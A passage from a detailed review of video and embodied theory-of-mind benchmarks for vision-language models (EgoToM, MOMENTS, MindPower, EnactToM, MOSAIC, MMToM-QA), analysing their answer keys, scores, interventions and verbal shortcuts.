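The joint score rose by 21 points to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from coin tosses. LLaVA-Next-Video started so low because it kept giving the same answer to both versions. Anything that disrupted this pattern, including random noise, could have raised the joint score towards 25% without improving the model's ability to infer beliefs. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with a push in a random direction. The separate scores are better evidence of a real improvement, because their average rose from 48.0% to 57.7%, and noise alone would have left it near 50%.

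The scores reported for Qwen2-VL after the intervention can't all come from the same set of answers. They are 60.4% on open-door stories, 97.4% on closed-door stories and 31.2% for getting both versions of a story right. If the model got 39.6% of the open-door versions and 2.6% of the closed-door versions wrong, at most 42.2% of the stories could contain an error, so it must have got both versions right in at least 57.8% of them.

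One possible explanation is that the researchers used different strengths, or different numbers of heads, for different columns. That would also weaken the evidence from LLaVA-Next-Video. A push that only favoured one answer, such as the room where white was first, would raise the score on one version and lower it on the other. Both of LLaVA-Next-Video's scores rose, which would rule out such a bias if they came from the same setting. If each score came from its own best setting, pushes towards opposite answers could have produced the two gains.

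## Tests on films and first-person recordings

The simulator behind MMToM-QA records what Emily believes at every moment, but no such record exists for a real person. A camera can show a woman walking to her fridge, but not whether she thinks there is milk inside or has forgotten what she came for. Researchers who test models on real footage have to write the answer key using their own judgement of what people believe, and they have no record to check it against.

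Real footage also contains evidence that a simulated search lacks. People frown, hesitate, glance at each other, and say what they think or lie about it. Editing can provide evidence too, as when a film cuts from a character's face to a letter on a table to show that the character has noticed the letter. Such cues can make an inference easier, but researchers have little control over them.

### How EgoToM gets a belief from a recording

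*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses footage from Ego4D, a large collection of videos recorded by people wearing cameras during everyday activities. Human narrators had already described these videos in short time-stamped lines, such as "C picks a pair of scissors", where C is the wearer. The researchers selected five-minute clips with 60 to 180 lines of narration, mostly about the wearer.

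GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from the narration of the whole clip, without the video. It picked a moment in the second half when the wearer moves on to something new, then wrote down the wearer's goal from that point, the next three actions, and a belief that would have led to those actions. In the example in its prompt, the wearer picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle. The goal is to sew a piece of cloth, and the belief is that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye.

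GPT-4 Turbo had the narration of what happened next when it produced these beliefs, while a model taking the test gets the clip only up to the chosen moment. Knowing the next actions narrows down the possible beliefs but rarely leaves only one. For example, someone might trim a thread because its end has frayed and still thread the needle next. The answer key doesn't draw on anything the wearers said about their own beliefs. The action questions have a firmer basis, because the rest of the recording shows what the wearer did.

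GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong options using the correct answers and the narration up to the chosen moment, but not the later narration. It proposed other goals, and other beliefs and actions that would suit the true goal. This makes the belief questions hard, because knowing that the wearer is sewing doesn't rule out any of the four options.

The method left clues to the right answer, and the researchers tried to remove them. The invented actions contained more adverbs than the real ones, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo simplify them. Many invented goals involved doing something for a class, a tutorial or a competition. Deleting these left three options for each goal question. The researchers also dropped questions that GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3.1 405B could reliably answer from the question and options alone. Finally, they watched the remaining videos and kept 351 goal questions, 334 belief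 questions and 354 action questions.

Their checklist for this last step allowed a question to stay even if the keyed answer "isn't all that accurate", as long as the alternatives were worse. The keyed answer is therefore the best option offered, but it may not describe exactly what the wearer believed.

### What the camera reveals and hides

A wearable camera shows the wearer's hands and much of what the wearer could see, so it is easier than in other videos to tell whether the person noticed an object. In one EgoToM clip, the wearer has already checked the oil tank of a lawn mower. A viewer who remembers this can rule out the answer option that the wearer thinks the oil is low.

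A first-person clip doesn't show the camera wearer's face, where in the picture the wearer is looking, or anything the wearer learned before the clip began. When other people are present, a model also has to separate their actions from the wearer's. *EgoGapBench* (2026) tests how well models choose an action for the camera wearer in such scenes. When an added wrong option named an action visible in the video, GPT-4o chose it 35.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% when the option named a random action from another video.

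Sharing the wearer's view also makes false beliefs harder to test. In the Sally-Anne test, the child sees Anne move the marble while Sally is away. If Sally had been wearing the camera, it would have left the room with her, and a viewer would know no more than she did. EgoToM has no separate category of false beliefs, and its belief statements concern the state of objects or the progress of a task. A model could often answer from the scene alone, such as from a computer that still lacks parts, without considering that the wearer might be wrong. GPT-4 scored 12% on MMToM-QA's false-belief questions because it confused belief with reality, but the same confusion would probably lower its score on EgoToM only slightly.

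### Scores on EgoToM

Four people at Meta, where the researchers worked, answered 225 questions in total. They knew nothing about the project beforehand and watched only the last 5 or 30 seconds before the chosen moment. Liu, Li and colleagues later read the scores off EgoToM's charts and added newer models in *Video-Only ToM* (2026). The table gives percentages of correct answers. "Whole clip" means everything up to the chosen moment.

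| | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| People, last 30 seconds | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| People, last 5 seconds | 89 | 71 | 77 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, last 30 seconds | 87 | 53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole clip | 83 | 45 | 42 |
| VideoLLaMA2 72B, last frame | 83 | 54 | 47 |
| VideoLLaMA2 72B, whole clip | 85 | 46 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whole clip | 86 | 47 | 40 |

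The best models nearly matched people on goals but were far behind on beliefs and next actions. A goal such as collecting and organising bundles of wheat applies to much of a clip, so a model has many chances to recognise it, while a belief about whether the next bundle is ready may depend on a few seconds of footage.

VideoLLaMA2 answered belief questions better from one frame than from the whole clip. It takes eight frames from a video of any length, so fewer of them show the final moments of a longer clip. People did no better with the longer extract either, which suggests that many answers depend on what happens at the very end. The narrators' time stamps were also imprecise, and the last frames sometimes show the camera wearer starting the next action. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues think people may have made better use of this than models did, which would explain part of the human lead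 in predicting next actions.

GPT-4 Turbo still scored higher on beliefs when given the last frame (50%) than when given the last narrated action (34%). In one clip, the camera wearer reaches for a pair of scissors at the end, but the narration doesn't mention it.

Two more recent models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B, both scored 51.3% on EgoToM's belief questions, no better than GPT-4 Turbo on the last 30 seconds. On next actions, Qwen scored 44.4% and Gemini 55.6%, well above the earlier scores. These appear to be the newest published EgoToM results, and they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

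### Does VisionToM improve inference or attention?

Liu and colleagues also tried to raise models' scores on EgoToM from video alone, without narration. Their method, VisionToM, adds numbers to the outputs of selected attention heads while the model answers. GridToM's intervention did this too, but VisionToM uses a different method to find the directions in which to shift the outputs, and it combines two of them.

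The first direction is meant to strengthen the model's use of the image. A program makes small changes to a video's pixels, each chosen to make the correct answer less likely. For each head, the direction is the average difference between its outputs for the original and altered videos:

δᵥ = (1/S) × Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

Here xᵢ⁺ is the head's output for original video i, xᵢ⁻ is its output for the altered version, and S is the number of pairs.

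The second direction, δₜ, is meant to guide reasoning. The researchers give the model the same video with either a correct or an incorrect answer. Incorrect answers can differ from the correct one in many ways, so the researchers sort the model's outputs for them into clusters. For each cluster, they train a small network to predict the shift that would turn those outputs into the ones for correct answers.

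Probes, the small classifiers also used in GridToM, identify the heads that best distinguish the two sides of each pair. VisionToM then replaces a selected head's output x with x + α(δᵥ + δₜ), where α sets the strength of the change. Liu and colleagues used 30% of EgoToM's questions, with their answers, to find the directions and the other 70% to test them. The next table shows the results in percent.

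| | LLaVA-Next-Video 7B, goal | LLaVA-Next-Video 7B, belief | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, goal | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 61.5 | 38.9 | 87.0 | 43.6 |
| Visual direction only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 89.8 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning direction only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 89.0 | 50.9 |
| Both | 74.5 | 45.3 | 91.5 | 59.8 |
| Random direction | 62.1 | 39.2 | 86.2 | 43.6 |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the gains don't come from merely disturbing the model. LLaVA's gain on beliefs is small, about 15 more correct answers out of 234, while Qwen's is about 38.

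The visual direction alone produced almost all of LLaVA's improvement on goal questions, which is consistent with the model using the image better. It barely changed LLaVA's belief score, which improved because of the reasoning direction. Qwen's belief score improved most when the two directions were combined. However, the visual direction isn't a pure measure of attention, because the program altered the videos specifically to make the correct answer less likely.

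A gain from the reasoning direction doesn't have to mean better inference, either. VisionToM learns this direction from EgoToM's own correct and incorrect options. GPT-4 Turbo based the correct options on the narration of what happened next and invented the incorrect ones as alternatives, so the two sets may differ in wording or detail. The direction could make a model more sensitive to such differences. Running VisionToM without the video would help test this.

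Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which models had to write their own answers. With VisionToM, the share of LLaVA's belief answers that were both correct and informative rose from 19.2% to 30.8%. The prompt had no answer options, so their wording can't explain this gain. In one clip, the camera wearer is assembling a computer. A smaller Qwen model first answered that the wearer thought the computer was finished, but with VisionToM it answered that parts were still missing, which matched the answer key. The correction may reflect a more accurate perception of the computer, a better inference about the wearer, or both.

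The researchers then applied the directions learned from EgoToM to MMToM-QA. With video alone, the smaller Qwen model's belief score rose from 47.0% to 64.3%, which they see as a sign that the reasoning transfers. But always answering that the person thinks the object is in the container would score 66.7%, so the model may have improved just by choosing that answer more often. The evidence that VisionToM improves belief inference is suggestive at best.

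### What counts as the right answer in a film

*MOMENTS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses 168 short films, averaging about 15 minutes each. Sixteen annotators wrote 2,335 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The questions cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, what a character can perceive, and non-literal communication such as sarcasm and lies.

One intention question is why an old man gives a beer to a bearded man and leaves the cabin. The answer is that he wants the bearded man to follow him so they can talk outside. One belief question is what a woman with a ponytail thinks of a man watching television. The answer is that he is aggressive. This is an opinion about his character, so it is harder to check against the scene than a belief about what is in a fridge. The first version of the paper by Villa-Cueva and colleagues illustrates the belief category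 with a mother who pretends to be surprised by a birthday cake because she thinks her daughter believes it is a surprise.

Agreement among viewers is a reasonable standard for judging what the woman with the ponytail thinks, because she is fictional and the only evidence is what the writer, actors and editor put on screen. One annotator wrote each question and its answer. Three other people then answered a random sample of 100 questions after watching each film from the start to the relevant moment. Their answers matched the annotator's 86.3% of the time on average, and the majority's choice matched 91.0% of the time.

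Two of these viewers chose the same option 80% of the time on average. With four options, people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The viewers therefore agreed well. But the sample mixes all seven categories, so it doesn't show whether they agreed as often about beliefs.

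*MovieGraph-ToM* (2026), another test based on films, first builds a graph of the social and causal relations in a story and calls it the ground truth. A graph can keep the answers consistent, but it is still an interpretation of the film.

### Writing options that don't give the answer away

In an early trial of MOMENTS, models given only the questions and answer options scored 55–61%. Villa-Cueva and colleagues changed how the annotators worked. One annotator wrote a question and its correct answer, and another wrote three wrong answers meant to sound equally plausible. A language model, at first GPT-4o-mini and later GPT-4o, then tried to pick the correct answer without seeing any of the film. It tried six times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software flagged the set of options as biased if the model was right at least five times.

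A model guessing at random would get at least five out of six right less than once in 200 times, so a flag was good evidence of a clue. But the threshold is lenient, because a question that the model guessed correctly four times would pass. On the finished test, the same models scored 35–40% without context, well below their scores in the trial but still above the 25% expected from guessing.

### What video and sound add to the transcript

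Villa-Cueva and colleagues compared four kinds of input: a transcript of the dialogue, the transcript with video, the soundtrack, and the soundtrack with video. The table gives percent accuracy across all seven categories when models received only the relevant scene, which averaged about 42 seconds.

| | Transcript | Transcript and video | Sound | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 72B | 62.1 | 67.7 | – | – |
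| InternVL2.5 78B | 52.2 | 61.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 45.8 | 56.2 | 48.5 | 55.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 39.6 | 48.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2 7B | 38.4 | 43.1 | 34.2 | 43.6 |

Video helped every model, but the best one scored 62.1% from the dialogue alone. For the smaller models without sound input, adding video to the transcript raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points on beliefs and 5.9 on intentions. Models that also accept sound gained 6.0 and 6.6 points.

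Adding video to the soundtrack produced larger gains, 15.0 points on beliefs and 12.4 on intentions. Villa-Cueva and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the models' poor performance with sound alone, so the larger gains don't mean that video is more informative when a model can hear the characters. A soundtrack carries tone of voice and background noise that a transcript omits, but only Qwen did better with the soundtrack than with a transcript, and that advantage disappeared once it also had the video.

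Models usually scored lower when given the film from the beginning, even though the earlier footage supplies the characters' backgrounds. They received 64 frames either way, but with the longer footage these were spread over about six and a half minutes instead of 42 seconds, so a brief glance that reveals what someone intends could easily fall between frames.

Newer models haven't clearly outperformed older ones on MOMENTS. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) reports results on 325 MOMENTS questions, using frames from the films. GPT-4o scored 70.7%, Gemini 3 Flash 64.8% and GPT-5.2 63.0%. With so few questions, each score could be off by about five points, so GPT-4o's lead may be partly due to chance.

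Park and colleagues also tested a prompt that asks a model to describe what is visible, then interpret the situation, then judge which answer fits social norms. With this prompt, accuracy on intention questions was 8.6 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had itself lowered accuracy, so part of this gain only made up for that loss.

### What each kind of video can verify

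A simulator lets researchers look up what a simulated person believed and whether it was true. They can also make two versions of a scene that differ only in what the person saw, as in GridToM. But they can't verify from the simulator that real people would behave that way. EgoToM uses recordings of real people, which show how the wearers moved and what they did next, but not what they believed. MOMENTS has human faces and voices, though the people are acting from a script.

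The two kinds of test also differ in whether models do better on beliefs or goals. On EgoToM, every model scored higher on goals than on beliefs, but the newest result on MMToM-QA shows the reverse. *Who Knows What* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 98.0% on belief questions and 49.7% on goal questions. GPT-5.4 missed only six of the 300 belief questions, so it must have answered at least 94 of the 100 false-belief questions correctly.

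The answer options probably explain much of this reversal. In MMToM-QA, the container that a person is about to open usually indicates the answer to the belief question, while the goal question requires remembering what the person has already passed up. In EgoToM, the goal options describe different activities, while the belief options all fit the same activity. Neither pattern shows that goals or beliefs are harder for models to infer in general.

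Low belief scores on EgoToM are also harder to interpret than low scores on MMToM-QA, because people disagreed with EgoToM's answer key on 28% of the belief questions. The viewers may have been wrong in some cases and the key in others, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which.

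## Tests in which the model must act on what it infers

Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table. While she is out, David puts it in the fridge, and when she comes back she walks around looking for it. A household robot that has watched all this might correctly answer the usual test question by saying that Alice thinks the apple is on the table. To help her, it must also choose whether to tell her that David moved the apple or to fetch it. If the robot didn't see where David put the apple, it can only tell her that he moved it. To fetch it, the robot must know where it is, recognise that Alice wants it and carry out the steps in the right order.

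In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is reporting what someone believes when asked, from functional theory of mind, which is acting on that understanding. A model can have either without the other. A robot that always brings people whatever has gone missing would help Alice without considering what she thinks. *Watch-And-Help* already required an agent to infer a goal and help with it. Three tests from November 2025 to August 2026 also require the agent to consider what the other person or agent knows.

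### From watching Alice to fetching the apple

The scene with the apple comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MindPower*. Their benchmark has 590 scenes made with two household simulators, VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld, in eight home layouts. The model watches a video, with any dialogue supplied as text, and writes its answer in six steps. For Alice, the annotators' reference answer runs roughly as follows:

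- **Perception:** Alice puts the apple on the table and leaves, David moves it to the fridge, and Alice returns and walks around.
- **Belief:** Alice thinks the apple is on the table, but I believe it is in the fridge.
- **Desire:** I want to help her find it.
- **Intention:** I will take it out of the fridge and hand it to her.
- **Decision:** I need to correct her false belief by giving her the apple.
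- **Action:** walk(fridge), open(fridge), pick(apple), walk(Alice).

The researchers call this approach "robot-centric" because the model has to keep its own belief separate from Alice's and then decide what to do. In MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, the model only answers questions about the people in the video. The model reasons from the robot's viewpoint, but the picture comes from a fixed camera facing the place where the object went missing.

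In 390 of the scenes, the task is to correct a false belief. Someone moves an object, and another person comes looking for it. Sometimes the object ends up out of view, for example when a character carries it from the kitchen to the bedroom. The reference action is then to remind the person that the object has moved, since the robot can't know where to fetch it from.

The other 200 scenes require the model to infer an unstated goal and help achieve it. In one, a person puts a carrot on a cutting board and starts searching, probably for a knife. In another, a person is reading when the power fails and gets up to look for candles. Some scenes involve a child who can't reach a high place or a man in a wheelchair whose path is blocked.

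GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the stories, and five annotators removed implausible ones. One of the prompts includes a faulty example, in which Mark carries some perfume to the living room, then goes back to the bathroom and searches where it used to be. He has just moved the perfume himself, so he has no false belief to correct. The annotators may have removed stories with this flaw.

The false-belief scenes also have a weakness as a test of belief inference. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can misread the opening events and still act correctly if it identifies where the object ended up. Matching scenes in which Alice saw David move the apple, and needed no help, would show whether a model always fetches the moved object.

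### What a MindPower score measures

No robot carries out the plans. A program compares the model's list of actions with a single reference list, using two measures. Action correctness is the share of the reference actions that the model also listed. The other measure, which the paper calls "success rate", also takes account of order:

SR = (2R₁ + 3R₂ + 5R_L) / 10

R₁ measures how many single actions the two lists share, and R₂ measures how many pairs of adjacent actions they share. R_L is based on the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both lists. Closing the fridge before walking to Alice would lower R₂, because it separates two actions that are adjacent in the reference. A robot that told Alice where the apple was would match none of the four reference actions, even though she would then know where to look.

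For the written steps, a program measures how close the model's text is in meaning to the reference. GPT-4o also rates each whole answer from 0 to 10 for consistency and helpfulness. The table shows some of these scores, all on a scale of 0 to 100 except those in the last column.

| | Belief text | Decision text | "Success rate" | Action correctness | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 56.7 | 19.4 | 26.3 | 8.19 |
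| MindPower's trained model | 46.5 | 47.1 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 8.87 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 34.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 8.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 8.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from video | 28.4 | 26.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.07 |

The nine human participants matched only about a quarter of the reference actions. They are unlikely to have failed to help in three-quarters of such simple situations, so many of their plans were probably reasonable but different from the annotators'. A model's score of 2.9% therefore doesn't mean that only 2.9% of its plans would work. In GPT-4o's ratings, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the trained model both scored higher than people.

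To train their model, the researchers first finetuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the 80% of scenes reserved for training. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours those with higher rewards. To compute the reward, called Mind-Reward, they convert all six steps into short symbolic statements and measure how well these match the reference. Finetuning alone raised action correctness to 10.5%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 15.4%. Reinforcement learning without finetuning reached only 0.4%.

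This is a large improvement over GPT-4o, but the comparison favours the trained model. It was trained on hundreds of the annotators' reference answers, while GPT-4o had two worked examples in its prompt. The training reward, Mind-Reward, also weights single matches, neighbouring pairs and overall order at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, as the "success rate" does, so the researchers trained the model on nearly the same measure they used to test it. Some of its gain must come from learning how the annotators write plans.

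The format of the actions can explain low MindPower scores, but navigation can't, since nothing moves. Three models scored zero on both action measures in at least one setting because they wrote commands such as "scan" and "identify", which the simulated robot can't carry out. Poor perception is another likely cause. Models often described clothing or furniture but overlooked who moved what, and some assumed that a person in a kitchen wanted to clean it when she was searching for something. Smaller models did much better on scenes with dialogue, where the text states more of what people want.

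The researchers tested whether writing out the earlier steps helps. GPT-4o's action correctness was 2.9% when it wrote them out, 0.8% when it gave only a decision and actions, and 0.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These differences are small next to the human score of 26.3%. The printed prompt for ordinary reasoning lacks the two worked examples in the other prompts, which could account for the 0.9% result. MindPower has no condition in which the model receives the correct beliefs and only has to plan, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in planning.

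### Making success depend on what a partner knows

EnactToM runs the actions that language models choose for two to four agents in a simulated house. A task counts as solved only if the right objects end up in the right state. Each agent receives private facts, can't enter some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. Of the 300 tasks, 57% also limit who can message whom.

In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in the closet, which it can't enter. Agent 2 knows neither fact but can carry the frame. The team succeeds if agent 0 realises that the others don't know which cabinet to use and tells one of them in time. In the published log, agent 0 spends 15 turns on other jobs. Agent 1 guesses the wrong cabinet, and agent 2 puts the frame there. Agent 0 doesn't send the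 right answer until turn 16, when the episode is nearly over.

Half of the tasks are purely cooperative. In the other half, agents also have private objectives, so they must divide their effort and decide what to reveal.

Juneja and colleagues write each goal in a formal planning language that can include knowledge as well as physical facts. K_B(φ) means that agent B knows fact φ, either from seeing it or from a message. If φ is "the bowl is on the table", then

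K_A(K_B(φ))

means that A knows that B knows the bowl is on the table. The number of nested K's, from one to three, is the task's depth. An agent that opens a fridge makes "the fridge is open" true, but a partner in another room still doesn't know it.

However, only the physical part of the goal decides whether the team succeeded. The knowledge part supplies the questions that each agent answers at the end, such as what agent 2 would report about whether a cabinet is open. A task of depth three therefore has a question with three levels of knowledge, but the agents may be able to complete it with simpler reasoning.

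### How EnactToM checks and renews its tasks

An automated coding agent writes the tasks. It starts with the formal goal, then writes the instructions and private facts to fit it. The private facts may include a constraint, such as "You cannot enter hallway_2", but not a plan for working together. When the researchers relaxed this rule, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow instructions without considering what their partners knew.

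Software then checks the goal's syntax and depth. A planning program searches for a sequence of movements, observations and messages that would achieve the whole goal within the limits. Two language models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, score the task on eight criteria, including whether every agent is necessary, and both must approve it. The researchers checked 50 tasks by hand and judged the stated depth correct in 49.

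The most useful check for interpreting failures is a trial run in which every agent knows all the private facts. If the agents still fail, the generator rejects the task, because the failure must come from finding objects, moving around or the task itself. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

To keep the benchmark difficult as models improve, the generator receives examples of earlier tasks, most of which current models have failed. Failed tasks make up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. New tasks then join the pool of examples for later rounds.

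### Saying and doing in EnactToM

The next table compares how often each model's team completed a task with how often its agents answered the knowledge questions correctly. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs per task. The last row is the plain average of the seven models.

| | Standard set, action | Standard set, questions | Hard set, action | Hard set, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
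| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| **Average** | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard set no model completed any task in all three runs, while the models answered 45% of the questions correctly. Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the 45% is an average over single runs. The matching average for action is 5.2%. When all three runs had to be correct, the models averaged about 16% on the questions and 0% on action. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000 if the runs were independent, so the zeros add little information beyond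 the low averages.

The gap between answering questions and acting is still wide on the hard set, but on the standard set both average about 19%. Gemini Flash even acted successfully more often than it answered correctly. The gap on the hard set may be partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the generator normally accepts a task only if the model used for checking fails it with private information and solves it with full information. This selects for failures in acting but not in answering the questions.

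The questions may also be easier than 45% suggests. A model has to report that a stated fact is true, false or unknown to its partner, so one that follows the answer format and guesses would be right about a third of the time. DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini didn't complete all their runs, and the researchers counted the missing ones as failures, which lowers those models' scores.

Each set has 150 tasks, but the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 40. For example, the overall shares of tasks solved at least once are all multiples of 2.5%, which is one task in 40. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little.

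### Does the trial run isolate belief inference?

The trial run with full information makes it unlikely that impossible tasks or unreachable objects caused most failures. It doesn't show that every tested model can reliably carry out the physical steps, because a task can pass if the checking model solves it. The results don't include scores for all seven models with full information, which would settle this. The researchers want to separate physical skill from coordination more clearly for weaker models.

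Sharing all the facts means the agents no longer have to work out what a partner doesn't know, but they also no longer have to decide which fact to send first, save messages for later or route them through someone else. Agent 0 in the picture-frame task may have known that its partners lacked the cabinet's number and put off the message for too long, which would be a failure of planning.

The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to coordination problems involving knowledge, such as withholding a crucial fact or sending a message to someone who couldn't use it. Some of their examples allow other explanations. In one, an agent opened a fridge and never told its partners. Opening it satisfied the physical goal, and the task may instead have failed because the agents were still looking for a bottle. In another, an agent closed a fridge that the team needed open, but its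 private objective was to have the fridge closed, so it was following one of two conflicting instructions.

Poor visual perception is unlikely to explain these failures, because the published logs show agents searching and acting through text commands such as "Open[fridge_34]" and receiving replies in text. EnactToM is set in a three-dimensional house, but it tests how language models use reported facts rather than whether they can infer a partner's knowledge from images.

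### A game with two boxes

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests whether models can communicate and interpret intentions through behaviour. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, puts two characters in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One character, Marie, knows which box has the reward. The other, the participant, has to find out from her movements, gaze, facial expressions and answers to three questions. After ten rounds, the box nearer to the participant opens.

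Marie either wants to help the participant or is competing with him. The researchers also tell the model how deeply to reason. At level 0, Marie acts on her own preferences without considering how the participant will interpret her actions. At level 1, she considers what he believes and tries to influence it. A helpful Marie should lead him to the reward at either level. A competing Marie should reveal the reward's location at level 0 by walking towards it, but at level 1 she should mislead him into choosing the empty box.

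The study tests 13 models, each with 50 trials in each of the four conditions. Eleven are vision-language models, one is the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, and the last is PCM-LLM, the researchers' system with a module for theory of mind. PCM-LLM produced the expected outcome in 70% to 92% of trials, depending on the condition. None of the other 12 models did significantly better than 50% in any condition.

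Changing the level from 0 to 1 had no significant effect on those 12 models' outcomes, movement, gaze, facial expressions or responses to Marie. They may still be able to reason at level 1, because the action prompt only tells Marie to match her strategy to her "theory of mind order", without explaining what the numbers mean. The prompt also says that she "may" mislead a participant she dislikes. When Qwen3-VL 4B told the participant the truth in all three answers of a competitive trial, it went against the test's prediction but didn't break its instructions.

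### Signals that nobody follows

Yan and colleagues score Marie's movement and gaze separately, from −1 (always pointing to the empty box) to 1 (always pointing to the reward). Most models scored near zero on at least one of the two, so their signals gave the participant little help in finding the reward. The gaze score counts looking at one box with a negative expression as pointing to the other, which is debatable.

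InternVL3.5 14B produced clear signals when Marie was helping, but the participant, played by the same model, didn't follow them. Another score measures how well his final choice matches her movement and gaze, with 0 meaning no relation. InternVL's score was near zero in every condition. PCM-LLM scored 0.90 when Marie competed at level 0 and −0.44 at level 1, where she often misled him.

Spoken help sometimes worked when gestures didn't. In one trial with MiniCPM-V 4.5, Marie turned towards the correct box, but the participant's recorded preferences stayed flat until she told him which box it was. In a trial with Qwen3-VL 8B, Marie named the right box, but he took a single step towards the wrong one.

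### Wrong beliefs or wrong turns?

Several failures in MOSAIC were unrelated to beliefs. LLaVA 7B, LLaVA 13B and Qwen3-VL 2B rarely got the participant nearer to one box than the other, so most of their trials ended without a choice. Other models favoured one side of the room regardless of where the reward was.

Some models also confused left and right. In one example, Marie decides to move towards the light brown box as a hint. The box is ahead of her on the left, but the model chooses "right forward", which takes her towards the other box. The participant makes the same kind of mistake when he says he wants to approach the dark brown box and then moves away from it. Both state their intentions clearly, and the errors come from converting a position in the room into a direction relative to the character's body.

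When choosing an action, each model receives an image from its character's viewpoint and a text list of both characters' positions, the directions they face and the coordinates of the boxes, so it doesn't have to judge positions from the image. The researchers replaced the image with a blank one for two models. MiniCPM-V 4.5 behaved much as before. InternVL3.5 8B's movement score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 when Marie was helping at level 0, so the image seems to have distracted it. Poor vision therefore doesn't explain these two models' failures, but this test doesn't show whether a model held a mistaken belief or made a wrong turn.

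PCM-LLM's success shows that the game can be won, and the researchers suggest that linking beliefs explicitly to actions may be enough. But PCM-LLM differs from the other systems in more than its theory-of-mind module. It chooses movements with a separate program and uses its language model mainly for conversation, so it doesn't have to turn coordinates into "left" or "right" in words. The other models are also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and no people played the game for comparison. The study also lacks a direct control in which each model is told which box to approach, to check whether it can get there.

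## Whether adding perception removes verbal shortcuts

Adding video removes only some of the verbal clues. A video has no narrator to hint at what a character doesn't know, but the question, the answer options and any written description can still reveal the answer.

### Three shortcuts and how to detect them

A model may be able to answer from the question and options alone, because one option sounds more sensible or a premise in the question points to it. Researchers can detect this with a question-only control, which removes the scene but keeps the question and options. If a model still beats chance, the wording contains clues to the answer.

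A model may also ignore the video and rely on the written description. The text-only condition can detect this. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who reads that Elizabeth is about to open the fridge can make a good inference about her beliefs without watching the video.

A shortcut is harder to notice when it comes from the program that generates the questions. If the program builds hundreds of questions from a few templates, the same kind of situation may always have the same correct answer. A model can exploit this pattern while watching the video, so removing the video won't necessarily reveal it. Researchers can write down the simplest rules that the templates allow and score those rules on the test as if they were models. They can also add questions that break the rules, as GridToM does by pairing every closed-door story with an open-door one.

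These controls show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model takes it when the whole scene is available.

### A rule that answers the belief questions

MMToM-QA has text-only and video-only conditions but no question-only control. It defines its question types precisely enough for us to work out part of what such a control could show.

Jin and colleagues balanced the number of questions of each type, but two of the three belief types have the same correct answer. The answer is always "thinks there is" in types 1.1 and 1.2 and "thinks there isn't" in type 1.3. A program that always chose "thinks there is" would therefore get 66.7% of the belief questions right without looking at the scene, while GPT-4 scored 62.0% after reading the full description.

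A slightly longer rule, which switches to "thinks there isn't" when the person isn't about to open that container, would get all 300 right. Type 1.3 is meant to test whether a model can use a person's earlier actions, but this rule uses only the latest one.

These scores are inferences from the type definitions, and Jin and colleagues do not report them. The three belief questions they print in full all fit the rule. A count over the whole released file would show whether there are exceptions.

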